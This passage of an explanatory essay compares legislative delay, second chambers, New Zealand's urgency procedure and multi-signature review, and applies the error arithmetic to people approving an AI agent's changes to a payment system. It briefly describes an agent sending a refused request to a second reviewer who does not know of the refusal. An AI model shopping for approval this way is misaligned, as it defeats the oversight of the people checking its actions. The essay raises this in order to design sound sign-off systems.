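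Borghetto also summarises two studies with different findings. Becker and Saalfeld compared labour and social security bills in 17 countries and found no overall link between the time a bill took and the number of governing parties or the distance between them. Much of the time was "lost" while bills waited between stages. Martin and Vanberg studied government bills in Germany and the Netherlands and found that a bill took longer when the minister's party was further from one of its coalition partners, but that distance from the opposition made no difference. They concluded that coalition partners used the time to check one another's ministers by holding hearings and consulting outside experts.

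So the number of days a bill takes is a poor measure of how carefully anyone reads it.

### Time in parliament and later amendments

Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, collected more than 2,500 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom adopted between 2006 and 2012, and recorded when each was first amended. They also noted how long each bill had spent in parliament and whether the government had published an *impact assessment*, a study of a proposed law's likely effects on, for example, public finances, small businesses and the environment.

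The results are *hazard ratios*. The hazard here is the rate at which a country amends laws it has not yet amended, and the ratio compares that rate between two groups of laws. Suppose that in a given month a country amends 10 of every 1,000 so far unamended laws that had no impact assessment. If laws with an assessment have a hazard ratio of 0.6, the country amends 6 in 1,000 of them. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means earlier amendment.

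Laws with an impact assessment had a rate of first amendment 32 to 42 per cent lower than laws without one (hazard ratios of 0.58 to 0.68, depending on what else the researchers took into account). Laws that spent longer in parliament had a higher rate. Among the 2,185 laws for which the researchers could include time in parliament, doubling that time was associated with a rate 6 or 7 per cent higher. They measured time on a logarithmic scale, and the hazard ratio was about 1.10 for each increase of about 2.7 times.

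This result is weak evidence that longer consideration does harm. It is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, and the standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.98 to 1.22. But it does not support the idea that laws last longer when parliaments take longer over them.

Slower lawmaking may reduce errors even if the laws that took longer to pass are not amended less often. Disagreement over a bill delays its passage and also makes later changes more likely, which could obscure the benefit of the delay. The invented figures below illustrate this with the share of laws that a parliament later amends.

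| | Quick passage | Slow passage |
|---|---|---|
| Routine bills | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Contested bills | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All bills | 16 of 100 (16%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

Slow passage helps both contested and uncontested bills here, but slow bills look worse overall because most of them are contested. Brenner and Fazekas controlled for the length of each law, economic growth and disagreement within the government, but these are only rough measures of how contested a particular bill was.

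The four countries also differed so much that the average describes none of them well. Doubling a law's time in parliament was associated with about a 29 per cent lower rate of first amendment in Italy and a 59 per cent higher rate in Hungary, with no clear difference in France or the United Kingdom. When Brenner and Fazekas counted every amendment instead of only the first, more time in parliament was associated with fewer amendments in Italy and France and more in Hungary and the United Kingdom.

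The result for impact assessments is stronger, but it varies too. Assessed laws lasted longer in France and Italy. In the United Kingdom, which has one of the most thorough systems, assessment made no clear difference. In Hungary the rate of amendment was more than four times as high for assessed laws, although only 31 of 1,140 laws had an assessment. Governments choose which laws to assess and can exempt emergency measures. Emergency laws probably need early revision anyway, so counting them as unassessed would make assessment look more effective than it is.

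When power passed between left and right, laws without an assessment had a rate of repeated amendment 30 per cent higher than before, and assessed laws had only about half the rate of unassessed ones. While the same side stayed in power, the two rates were almost the same. This pattern fits Brenner and Fazekas's view that assessments are partly a way for a government to protect its laws from its successors. If assessments worked mainly by catching mistakes, the government that made a law should also amend it less often if it was assessed. However, another of their models, which tracks the governing party's share of seats, shows a rate about 35 per cent lower for assessed laws even when that share has not changed, so assessments may do some of both.

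### What an amendment measures

Parliaments amend laws for many reasons besides error. They raise a tax rate, respond to a new technology, rename a ministry or carry out the promises of a newly elected government. If each of these amendments counts as an error, a country with an active government will appear to write bad laws.

Conversely, a bad law can stay unamended because nobody has noticed the mistake or because one of the parties whose consent is needed benefits from it. As the road budget showed, adding veto players makes a mistake harder to remove. Countries with many veto players may therefore appear to write better laws only because their laws are harder to change.

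It would be fairer to count only corrections of things that legislators did not intend. Lewallen (2016), in *Legislative Error and the "Politics of Haste"*, came closer to this by studying *star prints*. Congress issues these editions, marked with a small star on the title page, to replace documents that contain a mistake, even if only one word is wrong. Lewallen used star prints of US Senate committee reports from 1981 to 2012.

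Committees issued more corrected reports when the Senate had a new majority party, when one party controlled both chambers, and when committee members were inexperienced. Errors were also related to committee workload. In a later article for the London School of Economics, Lewallen adds that errors rose when Congress cut the budget of the office that helps members draft bills. One-party control raised the odds of an error by about 10 per cent.

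These findings are consistent with haste causing mistakes, since a party that controls both chambers can move quickly. But Lewallen inferred the haste from political conditions and did not measure how long lawmaking took. The measure also covers the reports that accompany bills, where a mistake usually does less harm than one in the law itself. A committee that checks its reports carefully might even issue more corrections than one that doesn't check them.

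His examples from bills are more alarming. A 2013 bill would have funded the entire federal government with 967 million dollars instead of 967 billion. A 2012 bill would have suspended new regulations until the "employment" rate fell below 6 per cent, when its sponsors meant unemployment. The House leadership prepared a correction, but the rule for debating it contained a typing error. Members noticed these mistakes before the bills became law, so they are also examples of review working.

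A long process can still end in a rush. The health insurance law that President Obama signed in March 2010 offered subsidies to people who bought insurance through an exchange "established by the State". Opponents argued that this excluded people in states that had left the job to the federal government, and the Supreme Court did not reject that argument until 2015. A congressional staff member quoted by Lewallen blamed the problem on the law's rushed passage, yet Congress had worked on it for most of a year. In January 2010 the Democrats lost the sixtieth Senate seat that they needed to overcome opposition, so the House accepted the Senate's text without the usual negotiations between the chambers over a final version. The total time Congress spent on the law is a poor measure of how carefully anyone checked its final wording, and the opposition's new power to block legislation had removed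 one of the last chances to revise it.

### A mistake that took 27 months to correct

The US Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 illustrates both the danger of haste and the drawbacks of friction. Republicans introduced it in the House of Representatives on 2 November, and President Trump signed it 50 days later, on 22 December. The Republicans meant to let businesses deduct the full cost of improving the inside of their buildings in the year they did the work. This immediate deduction applied only to assets that businesses would otherwise write off over 20 years or less. The explanation that accompanied the final bill gave building improvements a 15-year period, but the drafters left that period out of the law, so the improvements fell under the general 39-year rule for commercial buildings and did not qualify.

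A shop that spent $390,000 on a new interior could have deducted the whole sum at once under the intended rule, saving $81,900 that year at the 21 per cent corporate tax rate. Under the rule Congress passed, it could deduct about $10,000 a year, saving $2,100. This was worse than the old law, which had let businesses deduct half of such costs immediately.

Tax advisers were discussing the omission by early 2018. The negotiators had published the final text on 15 December, and both chambers had approved it by 20 December, so outside readers had five days to check it. They found this mistake quickly once they had time to look, and even a month between publication and the vote would probably have been enough to catch it.

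Congress corrected the mistake on 27 March 2020 in its emergency package for the Covid-19 pandemic, 826 days after the president signed the law and more than 16 times as long as the law had taken to pass. Hardly anyone defended the 39-year rule, but an ordinary bill to correct it needed more support in the Senate than the original law had. Republicans had passed the tax law under a special budget procedure that requires only a simple majority, while a correction needed 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to keep a bill from a vote. Democrats had taken no part in drafting the law and had little reason to help repair it without getting something in return.

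Another mistake in the same tax law gave farmers an unintended reason to sell their crops to cooperatives. The two parties corrected it in March 2018, in a deal that also expanded a tax credit for low-cost housing. A study of first amendments would count the law as amended after three months and would miss the mistake about building improvements.

The 2020 correction applied retroactively, so businesses could reclaim the tax they had overpaid. They could not recover the use of that money in the meantime or undo the delay to their renovations.

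Some legislatures can correct their mistakes quickly. The Indiana Lawyer's *In mad dash by state lawmakers, errors can happen* describes how Indiana's legislative leaders called members back for a single day to fix a handful of mistakes from earlier that year. The leader of the state senate said part-time legislatures with limited time and resources would occasionally make mistakes. A legislature that can correct its mistakes within months takes less risk by acting quickly than one that may need years.

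### How second chambers use their time

A second chamber gives a bill more time and another set of readers, but it can catch mistakes only if its members have time to read the bill. *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, by Brown and Garlick, examined 186,453 bills in 44 American states between 2009 and 2018. It measured checking by how often the second chamber passed bills that the first had passed, which averaged 73 per cent.

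Second chambers passed fewer of these bills in states with longer legislative sessions. Increasing session length from one standard deviation below the average to one above lowered the share passed by about 11 percentage points. Staff budgets and members' salaries made no separate difference. Whether different parties controlled the two chambers and how far apart their members' views were made little difference. In these states, the time available for checking mattered more than differences between the chambers, although Madison had expected protection to grow as the chambers became less alike.

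Utah's legislature passes an average of 462 bills in its seven-week annual session. Its members have no personal staff, and many have other jobs. Brown and Garlick estimate that a typical successful bill got 4.2 minutes on the floor of the chamber where it began and 2.2 minutes in the other, excluding time spent voting.

The state senate's rules also impose a delay by requiring two votes on each bill, at least 24 hours apart, but senators can skip one vote and often do. They held only one vote on 58 per cent of the successful bills that came from the house, compared with 33 per cent of their own. The senate therefore skipped the delay more often when it was the second reviewer. Its members may have been free riding, assuming that the house had already checked the bills.

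Brown and Garlick measure how often a second chamber stops bills, but a chamber may stop a bill for reasons unrelated to its quality. In 2018 Massachusetts had to ban horse racing temporarily because its senate failed to pass a bill that the house had approved six days earlier. The senate president was holding the bill back to retaliate against the house speaker, whose district contained the state's largest racing venue. Massachusetts is not among the 44 states they studied, but their measure would have counted this as checking.

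### Good bills lost and bad bills passed

Iaryczower, Katz and Saiegh (2012), in *Voting in the Bicameral Congress*, tried to estimate the errors themselves. Unlike Tsebelis's model, theirs assumes that each bill is either good or bad and that nobody knows which. Each legislator has some private information that is right more often than wrong, and also leans for or against the bill. Some vote according to their information, while others follow their leaning regardless. Senators treat the size of the majority in the House as evidence of the bill's quality.

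The researchers fitted the model to House bills from 1991 to 2006 for which Congress had recorded each member's vote. They estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of House members voted according to their information. On average, the Senate behaved as though it required a House majority of about four-fifths.

Iaryczower and colleagues call it a *type I error*, or false rejection, when Congress fails to pass a good bill, and a *type II error*, or false approval, when it passes a bad one. This differs from drug trials, where a type I error usually means accepting a drug that does not work. On average, the estimated probability of a false rejection was about twice that of a false approval. The same imbalance appeared in every policy area except appropriations, the bills that fund the government.

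The number of good bills Congress rejects and bad bills it passes depends on how many of each it considers, as well as on its error rates. Suppose it rejects 20 per cent of good bills and passes 10 per cent of bad ones. If it considers 100 of each, it rejects 20 good bills and passes 10 bad ones. If it considers 20 good bills and 180 bad ones, it rejects 4 good bills and passes 18 bad ones. Hamilton thought bad bills were common. If he was right, a legislature that seems biased towards rejection may still make more errors by passing bad bills than by rejecting good ones.

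The model infers a bill's quality from voting, and nobody graded the bills or checked how the laws turned out. A good bill, in this model, is roughly one that members would support if they could pool what they knew. If they all missed the same flaw, a bad bill would attract a large majority and the model would probably classify it as good. The estimates also measure the effect of having two chambers rather than the effect of taking more time.

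They do have an advantage over a purely spatial model like Tsebelis's. Such a model, using only members' voting records, predicted that the Senate would pass 84 of the House's judiciary bills and reject four. In fact, 72 failed and another 10 passed only after heavy amendment.

The data also show that the Senate usually killed bills by leaving them in the queue, so no senator had to give a reason or put a vote on record. It never took up more than a third of the bills it received. When it voted on an unamended House bill, it almost always passed it, with only one failure in 77 recorded votes and one in 432 voice votes. A system that holds AI agents' requests until someone reviews them could likewise reject good actions without anyone deciding to.

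### Urgency in New Zealand

Because New Zealand abolished its second chamber in 1950, select committees do much of the checking. These are small groups of members who examine a bill and hear from the public. A committee normally has six months and usually gives the public six weeks to comment. The government can use a procedure called urgency to shorten or skip these stages. A minister has to give a reason, but members do not debate it.

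*Faster is not better*, by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International New Zealand, counts how often New Zealand's Parliament passes bills under urgency. It leaves out budget bills and others that routinely move fast. Of the 156 remaining bills that the Parliament elected in 2023 had passed by the end of June 2026, 59 per cent went through under some form of urgency. In the previous Parliament, under a Labour government, the figure was 70 per cent.

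These totals combine very different uses of urgency. For 30 of the recent bills, urgency only meant that Parliament sat for longer hours, which shortens the queue without reducing the time for examination and may even increase it. Another 31 bills skipped some of the waiting periods or stages. A further 31, or 20 per cent of the total, went from introduction to passage with no public consultation. The share in the previous Parliament was 17 per cent, and most of those laws dealt with Covid-19. If haste causes errors, they should be most common among the 31 bills passed without consultation. The count cannot show whether they are, because it covers the procedure each bill went through and not how the law turned out. The time for public comment has also shrunk to an average of 28 days.

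Giving people time to comment on a bill does not guarantee that they will influence it. A law that lets police order people to leave a public place for up to 24 hours passed under urgency on 18 September 2026. It had been through a select committee, and according to News Wire's *Move-on orders law passes Parliament under urgency* (2026), more than 98 per cent of those who commented opposed it. The public could object to the bill but had no power to stop it. Their opposition does not prove that the law was a mistake, because people who write to a committee are not a representative sample.

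Urgency for some bills delays others, because they compete for the same hours. The New Zealand Parliament's *Hansard* (2026) for 3 September records a Green member's complaint that urgency had reduced the number of days for bills from ordinary members. He asked whether the next group of sittings would include such a day, and the minister in charge of the timetable answered "No." News Wire's *Nine sitting days left and about 100 bills still waiting in Parliament* (2026) reports that the government introduced a bill in August to keep under-16s off social media, and that the prime minister said on the same day that there was no time even for its first debate. News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026) reports that more than 60 bills were unfinished when members left for the election campaign. A new Parliament can take up such bills again, but some will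 have been delayed by months or years, and others will never return.

TINZ wants the government to have to meet a test before it can use urgency. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties goes further and proposes requiring the agreement of 70 per cent of members. That would add friction to the decision to skip the checks without changing ordinary lawmaking. But in a real emergency, a government with a narrow majority would need the opposition's consent to act quickly, and the opposition could demand something in return.

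## How a second or third signature changes the error rate

Like any rule that requires more consents, the 70 per cent threshold proposed for urgency in New Zealand would reduce false approvals but increase false rejections. When people make thousands of similar decisions, such as approving payments or software changes, the size of each effect can be calculated using probability theory. The basic calculation assumes that reviewers examine every request carefully and make mistakes independently. Both assumptions often fail in practice, which can remove much of the benefit of a second signature.

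### The arithmetic of unanimity

Tsebelis's veto players know what they want and disagree about it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines an organisation whose members want the same thing but make errors of judgement. A second approver who shares the first one's goals has no effect on the outcome in Tsebelis's model, but in Sah and Stiglitz's she can change a great deal, because she may notice a mistake that the first approver missed.

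Suppose each reviewer catches a harmful action with probability *d* and wrongly blocks a good one with probability *f*. Suppose also their errors are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely. If all *n* reviewers must approve, a harmful action gets through with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ and a good one with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

In the earlier example, a company's AI agent makes 1,000 changes a day to its payment system, 10 of them harmful. If each reviewer catches 80 per cent of harmful changes and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of good ones, requiring one signature lets through 2 harmful changes a day and blocks about 50 good ones. Requiring two lets through 0.4 harmful changes and blocks about 97 good ones, and requiring three lets through 0.08 and blocks about 141.

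The second signature stops 1.6 more harmful changes a day but also blocks 47 more good ones. It is worth adding if one harmful change does more damage than wrongly blocking about 29 good ones. The third signature stops only another 0.32 harmful changes a day and blocks another 45 good ones, so it is worth adding only if one harmful change does more damage than blocking about 140 good ones. For a fourth signature, that threshold rises to over 660.

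The figure climbs so steeply because each reviewer leaves fewer harmful changes for the next one to find. Any reviewer passes 95 per cent of good changes and 20 per cent of harmful ones, so a good change is 4.75 times as likely to reach the next reviewer. Each added signature therefore blocks 4.75 times as many good changes per harmful change caught as the signature before it.

The value of a second signature also depends on how many of the proposed changes are harmful. If 100 of the agent's 1,000 changes were harmful instead of 10, a second signature would be worthwhile once one harmful change did more damage than refusing about 3 good ones. What happens to a good change after a refusal matters too. If the agent can explain the change and get it approved an hour later, the company loses very little, so a second signature is easier to justify than if the refusal is permanent.

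Review also weakens the case for stopping the agent altogether. With two signatures, the company gets 893 good changes for every 0.4 harmful ones, so blocking everything would be worthwhile only if the average harmful change did more than 2,200 times as much damage as the average good change did good. When nobody checks, that threshold is 99 times.

### Two approvals out of three

The company need not insist on unanimity. It can let a change through when at least *k* of *n* reviewers approve it. If each reviewer approves with probability *p*, the change passes with probability

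Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers out of *n*. Take a harmful change, for which *p* is 0.2, and a rule of two approvals out of three. The probability that exactly two reviewers approve is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 9.6 per cent, and the probability that all three do is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The change therefore gets through 10.4 per cent of the time. The table applies the same formula to other rules.

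| Approvals needed | Harmful changes let through per day | Good changes blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.00 | 50 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.40 | 97 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.08 | 141 |
| 2 of 3 | 1.04 | 7 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 1 of 2 | 3.60 | 2 |

Requiring two approvals out of three produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, and requiring four out of five produces fewer than requiring three out of three. Under unanimity, one reviewer's unfounded objection can block a good change, but it can't under the two-of-three or four-of-five rule. If the company has three reviewers, requiring two approvals is the best rule whenever a harmful change is as bad as losing between about 2 and 140 good ones.

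Sah and Stiglitz derived that the best value of *k* is a simple majority when reviewers are equally prone to both errors and a proposal chosen at random is worth nothing on average. If proposals are worse than that on average, *k* should be higher. They also showed that *k* should increase with the size of the committee, but more slowly than the committee grows.

Extra reviews take time, but the company can save much of it. At five minutes a review, having three people each review all 1,000 daily changes would take 250 hours a day. If approval requires two votes out of three, the third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree. That happens about 97 times a day, so this rule takes only 5 per cent more work than having two people review everything. Reviewing in sequence saves less when every reviewer must approve. If the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved, she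 skips only 58 of her 1,000 reviews, because most changes are good and most good changes pass. Sah and Stiglitz point out that sequential review also adds delay.

The last row of the table shows what happens when one approval out of two is enough. An earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), calls this arrangement a *polyarchy* and compares it to a market, where an inventor whom one firm turns down can try another. This gives another chance to good ideas that the first firm misjudged, but also to bad ones. A company can create a polyarchy by accident if an AI agent can send a refused request to a second reviewer who does not know about the refusal. In that case, 3.6 harmful changes a day get through, nearly twice as many as with one reviewer. A sign-off system therefore has to record refusals and show them to anyone who sees the same request later.

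In principle, a company could make its decisions almost perfect by adding enough reviewers and choosing *k* well. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) traces this idea to a theorem about building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Sah thinks the idea is of little use to organisations, partly because perfection would take infinitely many reviewers and partly because people communicate imperfectly and pass on their errors.

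### Mistakes that every reviewer misses

Suppose 10 per cent of harmful changes are invisible to every reviewer, while each reviewer still catches 80 per cent of harmful changes overall. Each reviewer must then catch 8 of every 9 visible ones. Two reviewers together miss the invisible 10 per cent plus 1 in 81 of the rest, or about 11 per cent in total, instead of the 4 per cent they would miss if their errors were independent. Three reviewers still miss about 10 per cent.

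Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal this shared blind spot, because each catches 80 per cent of harmful changes with or without it. But it greatly reduces the value of adding signatures. A second signature is now worth adding only if the harm from one harmful change exceeds the benefit of about 53 good ones, up from 29. For a third, the threshold rises from 140 to about 450.

A less skilled second reviewer may be the better choice if her mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. Suppose the first reviewer catches 80 per cent of harmful changes and the second catches only 60 per cent, but their errors are unrelated. Together they miss 20 per cent of 40 per cent, or 8 per cent. Two reviewers who each catch 80 per cent but miss the same changes would together miss 20 per cent.

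People disagreed about the value of a similar second reviewer long before anyone wrote down these formulas. According to Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?*, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought a second legislative chamber was useless at best if it represented the same people as the first. James Wilson had argued in Pennsylvania that two such chambers could still gather more information than one. *An Informational Rationale for Congruent Bicameralism* (Rogers, 2001) supports Wilson with a mathematical model in which two chambers with identical preferences can produce better laws than one. The chambers in the model are "acoustically separated", meaning they deliberate apart. Members who work apart are more likely to make different mistakes, but separation doesn't help if they all rely on the same faulty information.

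On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars' worth of cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a wallet that released money only after several people had signed. The signers used a web interface from the wallet provider Safe. The attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the interface. It displayed a routine transfer while the signers' devices signed an instruction that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

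Bybit's signers had every reason to approve the transaction they saw on the screen. Ten more signers looking at the same interface would probably have approved it too. Independent information would have helped Bybit more than additional signatures. A single reviewer who decoded the instruction on a separate system, with software from another supplier, could have seen that it did not match the display.

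### When reviewers rely on each other

Adding a reviewer can also make the existing ones less careful. In Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?*, Rogers recalls that when he headed a university department, documents sometimes came back from a long list of reviewers with glaring errors. Each reviewer had apparently assumed that someone else would read the document carefully. He calls this *informational free riding* and argues that one reviewer with sole responsibility would have done better.

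This can happen even if everyone cares about the result. Suppose a careful reading finds every fault, and a reviewer considers the effort a quarter as bad as the loss she expects if nobody reads the document. A sole reviewer always reads it. With two reviewers, neither has a reason to change her behaviour when each reads carefully 75 per cent of the time. Her reading makes a difference only when the other reviewer skips the document, which happens 25 per cent of the time, so the expected benefit equals the effort. Both skip it 1 time in 16. With three reviewers, each reads carefully half the time, and all three skip it 1 time in 8.

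Real reviewers miss faults even when they read carefully, so a second reading has some value that this example omits. At the payment company, a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of harmful changes. Two reviewers who approve whatever they do not read will still catch more than one careful reviewer does if each properly reads at least 69 per cent of the changes. For three reviewers the threshold is 52 per cent. Rogers himself says that free riding causes failures only occasionally. A company can tolerate a fair amount of it before a second signature lets more harm through, although it still pays for both reviewers.

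The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) similarly warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites, the usual response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains Sagan's three mechanisms. Guards may do less because they expect colleagues to act. Managers may take more risks because they feel protected. And each new guard might be working for the attackers, just as each additional engine on an aircraft adds another chance of a fire that destroys the plane.

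Ghaffarzadegan simulated infiltrators, shirking and overconfidence. Infiltrators made security fall after an initial rise, and shirking made their effect worse. Overconfidence alone did not reduce security, but it left the site more exposed to infiltrators. These results depend on how strong he assumed each effect to be, and he had little data to base those assumptions on.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much the value of extra guards depends on assumptions about how they affect each other. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, two guards together are 84 per cent effective, three are 83 per cent effective and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness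 by 15 per cent of its current level. Total effectiveness then rose to about 92 per cent with five guards and declined only slowly afterwards. With a reduction of 5 per cent, it rose to almost 100 per cent and stayed there.

Bunn concluded that nobody knew the true shape of the curve, and that mock attacks could help reveal it. A company can test its reviewers similarly by planting harmful changes among the real ones. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the planted changes and their errors are independent, about 4 per cent should get past both. A much higher figure would suggest that they share a blind spot or relax at the same times. The test can only include harmful changes that somebody thought of, so it may miss blind spots that the testers share with the reviewers.

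Bunn also mentions that employers who need more guards in a hurry may overwork the ones they have, lower their standards or cut training. A second signature on every change would force the payment company to double its staff of reviewers, and the new reviewers might not be as good as the current ones.

### Approving against one's own judgement

A conscientious reviewer may have a good reason to approve a change that looks wrong to her. If every reviewer must approve, her vote matters only when all the others have approved, since any other refusal would block the change anyway. She should therefore consider how likely the change is to be harmful given that all the others think it is fine.

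Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that her vote will count only if the other eleven are convinced, and that eleven people are more likely to be right than she is. If every juror reasons this way, a jury that must be unanimous can convict more innocent people than one that needs fewer votes.

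The payment company could face the same problem. Suppose that one harmful change does as much damage as losing 100 good ones, and that three reviewers must approve each change. If two of them vote honestly and approve a change that the third distrusts, it is still 140 times as likely to be good as harmful, so the third would do better to approve it. But if all three always reasoned like this, none of them could learn anything from the others' approvals. In equilibrium, where no reviewer can do better by changing her own behaviour, each approves about 5 per cent of the changes she distrusts. This raises the number of harmful changes that get through from 0.08 a day to 0.13.

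The effect is much larger with more reviewers. If twelve must approve, each approves about 71 per cent of the changes she distrusts. Around 0.4 harmful changes a day get through and the company loses 161 good ones. With two honest reviewers, it would have had the same protection and lost only 97 good ones.

Sah and Stiglitz concluded that thinking strategically need not change how reviewers vote, provided each is more likely than not to approve a good project and to reject a bad one. But their proof compares only voting with one's own judgement and voting against it. They set aside approving every project regardless of one's judgement, because an organisation whose members did that would be better off with fewer of them. However, an organisation may not notice that some of its reviewers approve almost everything.

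*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) answers this criticism of unanimity by making the model more like a real trial. A jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal, and jurors can talk before they vote. Under general conditions, either change makes honest voting an equilibrium again, and unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

Both changes have a counterpart in software. A refused code change often goes back to its author for revision, so a refusal is more like a mistrial than an acquittal. This gives a reviewer with doubts less reason to suppress them. Reviewers can also discuss a code change, but this can spread one person's mistake to the others. They can avoid much of this by writing down their own verdicts before they talk.

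### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used second signatures for decades. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, particularly if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. In an independent check, each nurse compares the medicine with the prescription and works out the dose without knowing the other's answer.

In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check compared the observers' records with the patients' charts and counted the errors. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses double-checked 94 per cent of these, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 per cent of those required, were independent. In the rest, one nurse told the other something that the second nurse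 was supposed to verify for herself, such as the name of the drug.

Where policy required a double check, the observers recorded 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses that were not double-checked. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so an error did not necessarily endanger the child. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which adds up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

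The study provides good evidence against double checks as these nurses carried them out, but it included too few independent checks to tell us much about those. A person who approves an AI agent's action after reading the agent's own description of it is much like the second nurse in Sydney, who had already heard what she was supposed to find.

The results were better when nurses had a choice. Double-checking was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for a check on 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those 416 doses. Only seven of the checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which suggests that some asked because they were unsure, when a second opinion is especially useful. Alternatively, nurses who ask for a check may be more careful in other ways. If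 the first explanation is right, a company might gain more by letting its first reviewer ask for a second opinion than by requiring two signatures on everything.

Evidence from other hospitals is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and considered three of them to be of high quality. Only one of the three showed fewer errors with double-checking, and the review concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. Later writers have sometimes treated this as evidence that it fails. For example, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites the review as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t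 Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agreed that good studies were scarce but argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively.

One experiment did find a benefit. Researchers planted errors in a simulated emergency and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to double-check the medicines or have one nurse check them. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked noticed the errors, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs in the other group. The groups were small, and most pairs in both groups missed the errors.

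In an older comparison, real double checks fell short of the formula. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the comparison found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. The second nurse therefore appears to have caught about 29 per cent of the errors that the first would have let through. If she had caught 80 per cent, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6. At the payment company, a second reviewer who caught only 29 per cent of the remaining harmful changes, and still blocked 5 per cent of the good ones, would be worthwhile only if letting one harmful change through cost more than blocking about 81 good ones.

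A second nurse can miss an error because she doesn't check the faulty step, or because she checks it and sees nothing wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught when they double-checked, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and passed it. A checklist could help with skipped steps, but it would do little when a nurse has already looked at the mistake and accepted it.

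*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons people do not follow the procedure. It also warns that a record of a completed check does not prove that anyone checked independently. Similarly, a log of approvals for an AI agent's actions shows who approved each request but not whether they examined it.

### Bribes and stolen credentials

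Organisations also require two signatures to prevent dishonesty, a practice known as the *four-eyes principle*. If each official has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bribe, and the two decide independently, a briber has a 1 per cent chance of finding both willing.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), the economist Jan Schickora had participants play a game in which an official could accept a bribe and harm the public in return. In some rounds one person played the official, and in others a team of two had to decide jointly. The teams were more corrupt than the individuals. In their messages, talk of profit tended to outweigh concern for the people who would be harmed. A laboratory game carries no risk of prison or disgrace, so the result may not hold for real officials, but it suggests that the second official should decide separately, preferably without knowing who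 the first one is.

When an attacker steals signers' credentials rather than persuading them to approve, the risk depends on the number of authorised signers as well as the number of signatures required. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any particular signer's credentials, independently of the others. If there are two signers and both must approve, the attacker has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting both signatures. If the company authorises three more signers to cover holidays but still requires only two signatures, the chance rises to about 0.1 per cent. Requiring three signatures out of five lowers it to about 0.001 per cent.

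## When a waiting period is worth its cost

Unlike a sign-off rule, a waiting period lets an action go ahead when the time runs out unless somebody stops it. So the wait helps only if, before it ends, someone finds a fault, new information arrives, or a person the action would affect raises an objection. Whoever sees the problem must also be able to cancel the action, which the New Zealanders who opposed the police law could not do.

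### A formula for the best wait

Suppose an action is harmful with probability *p* and would then cause a loss *L*. If it is harmful, someone finds the fault at a detection rate of *r* per hour, which means that finding it takes 1/*r* hours on average. The chance that nobody has found it after *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). Each hour of waiting costs *c*, mainly because good actions take effect later. The net benefit of waiting *T* hours is

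*pL*(1 − e^(−*rT*)) − *cT*.

The first term is the expected loss that the wait prevents, and the second is what the wait costs. Waiting a little longer prevents further loss at a rate of *pLr*e^(−*rT*) per hour. This rate falls as time passes, because someone has probably found the fault already if there is one. The wait should end when the rate has fallen to *c*, which happens at

*T*\* = (1/*r*) ln(*pLr*/*c*).

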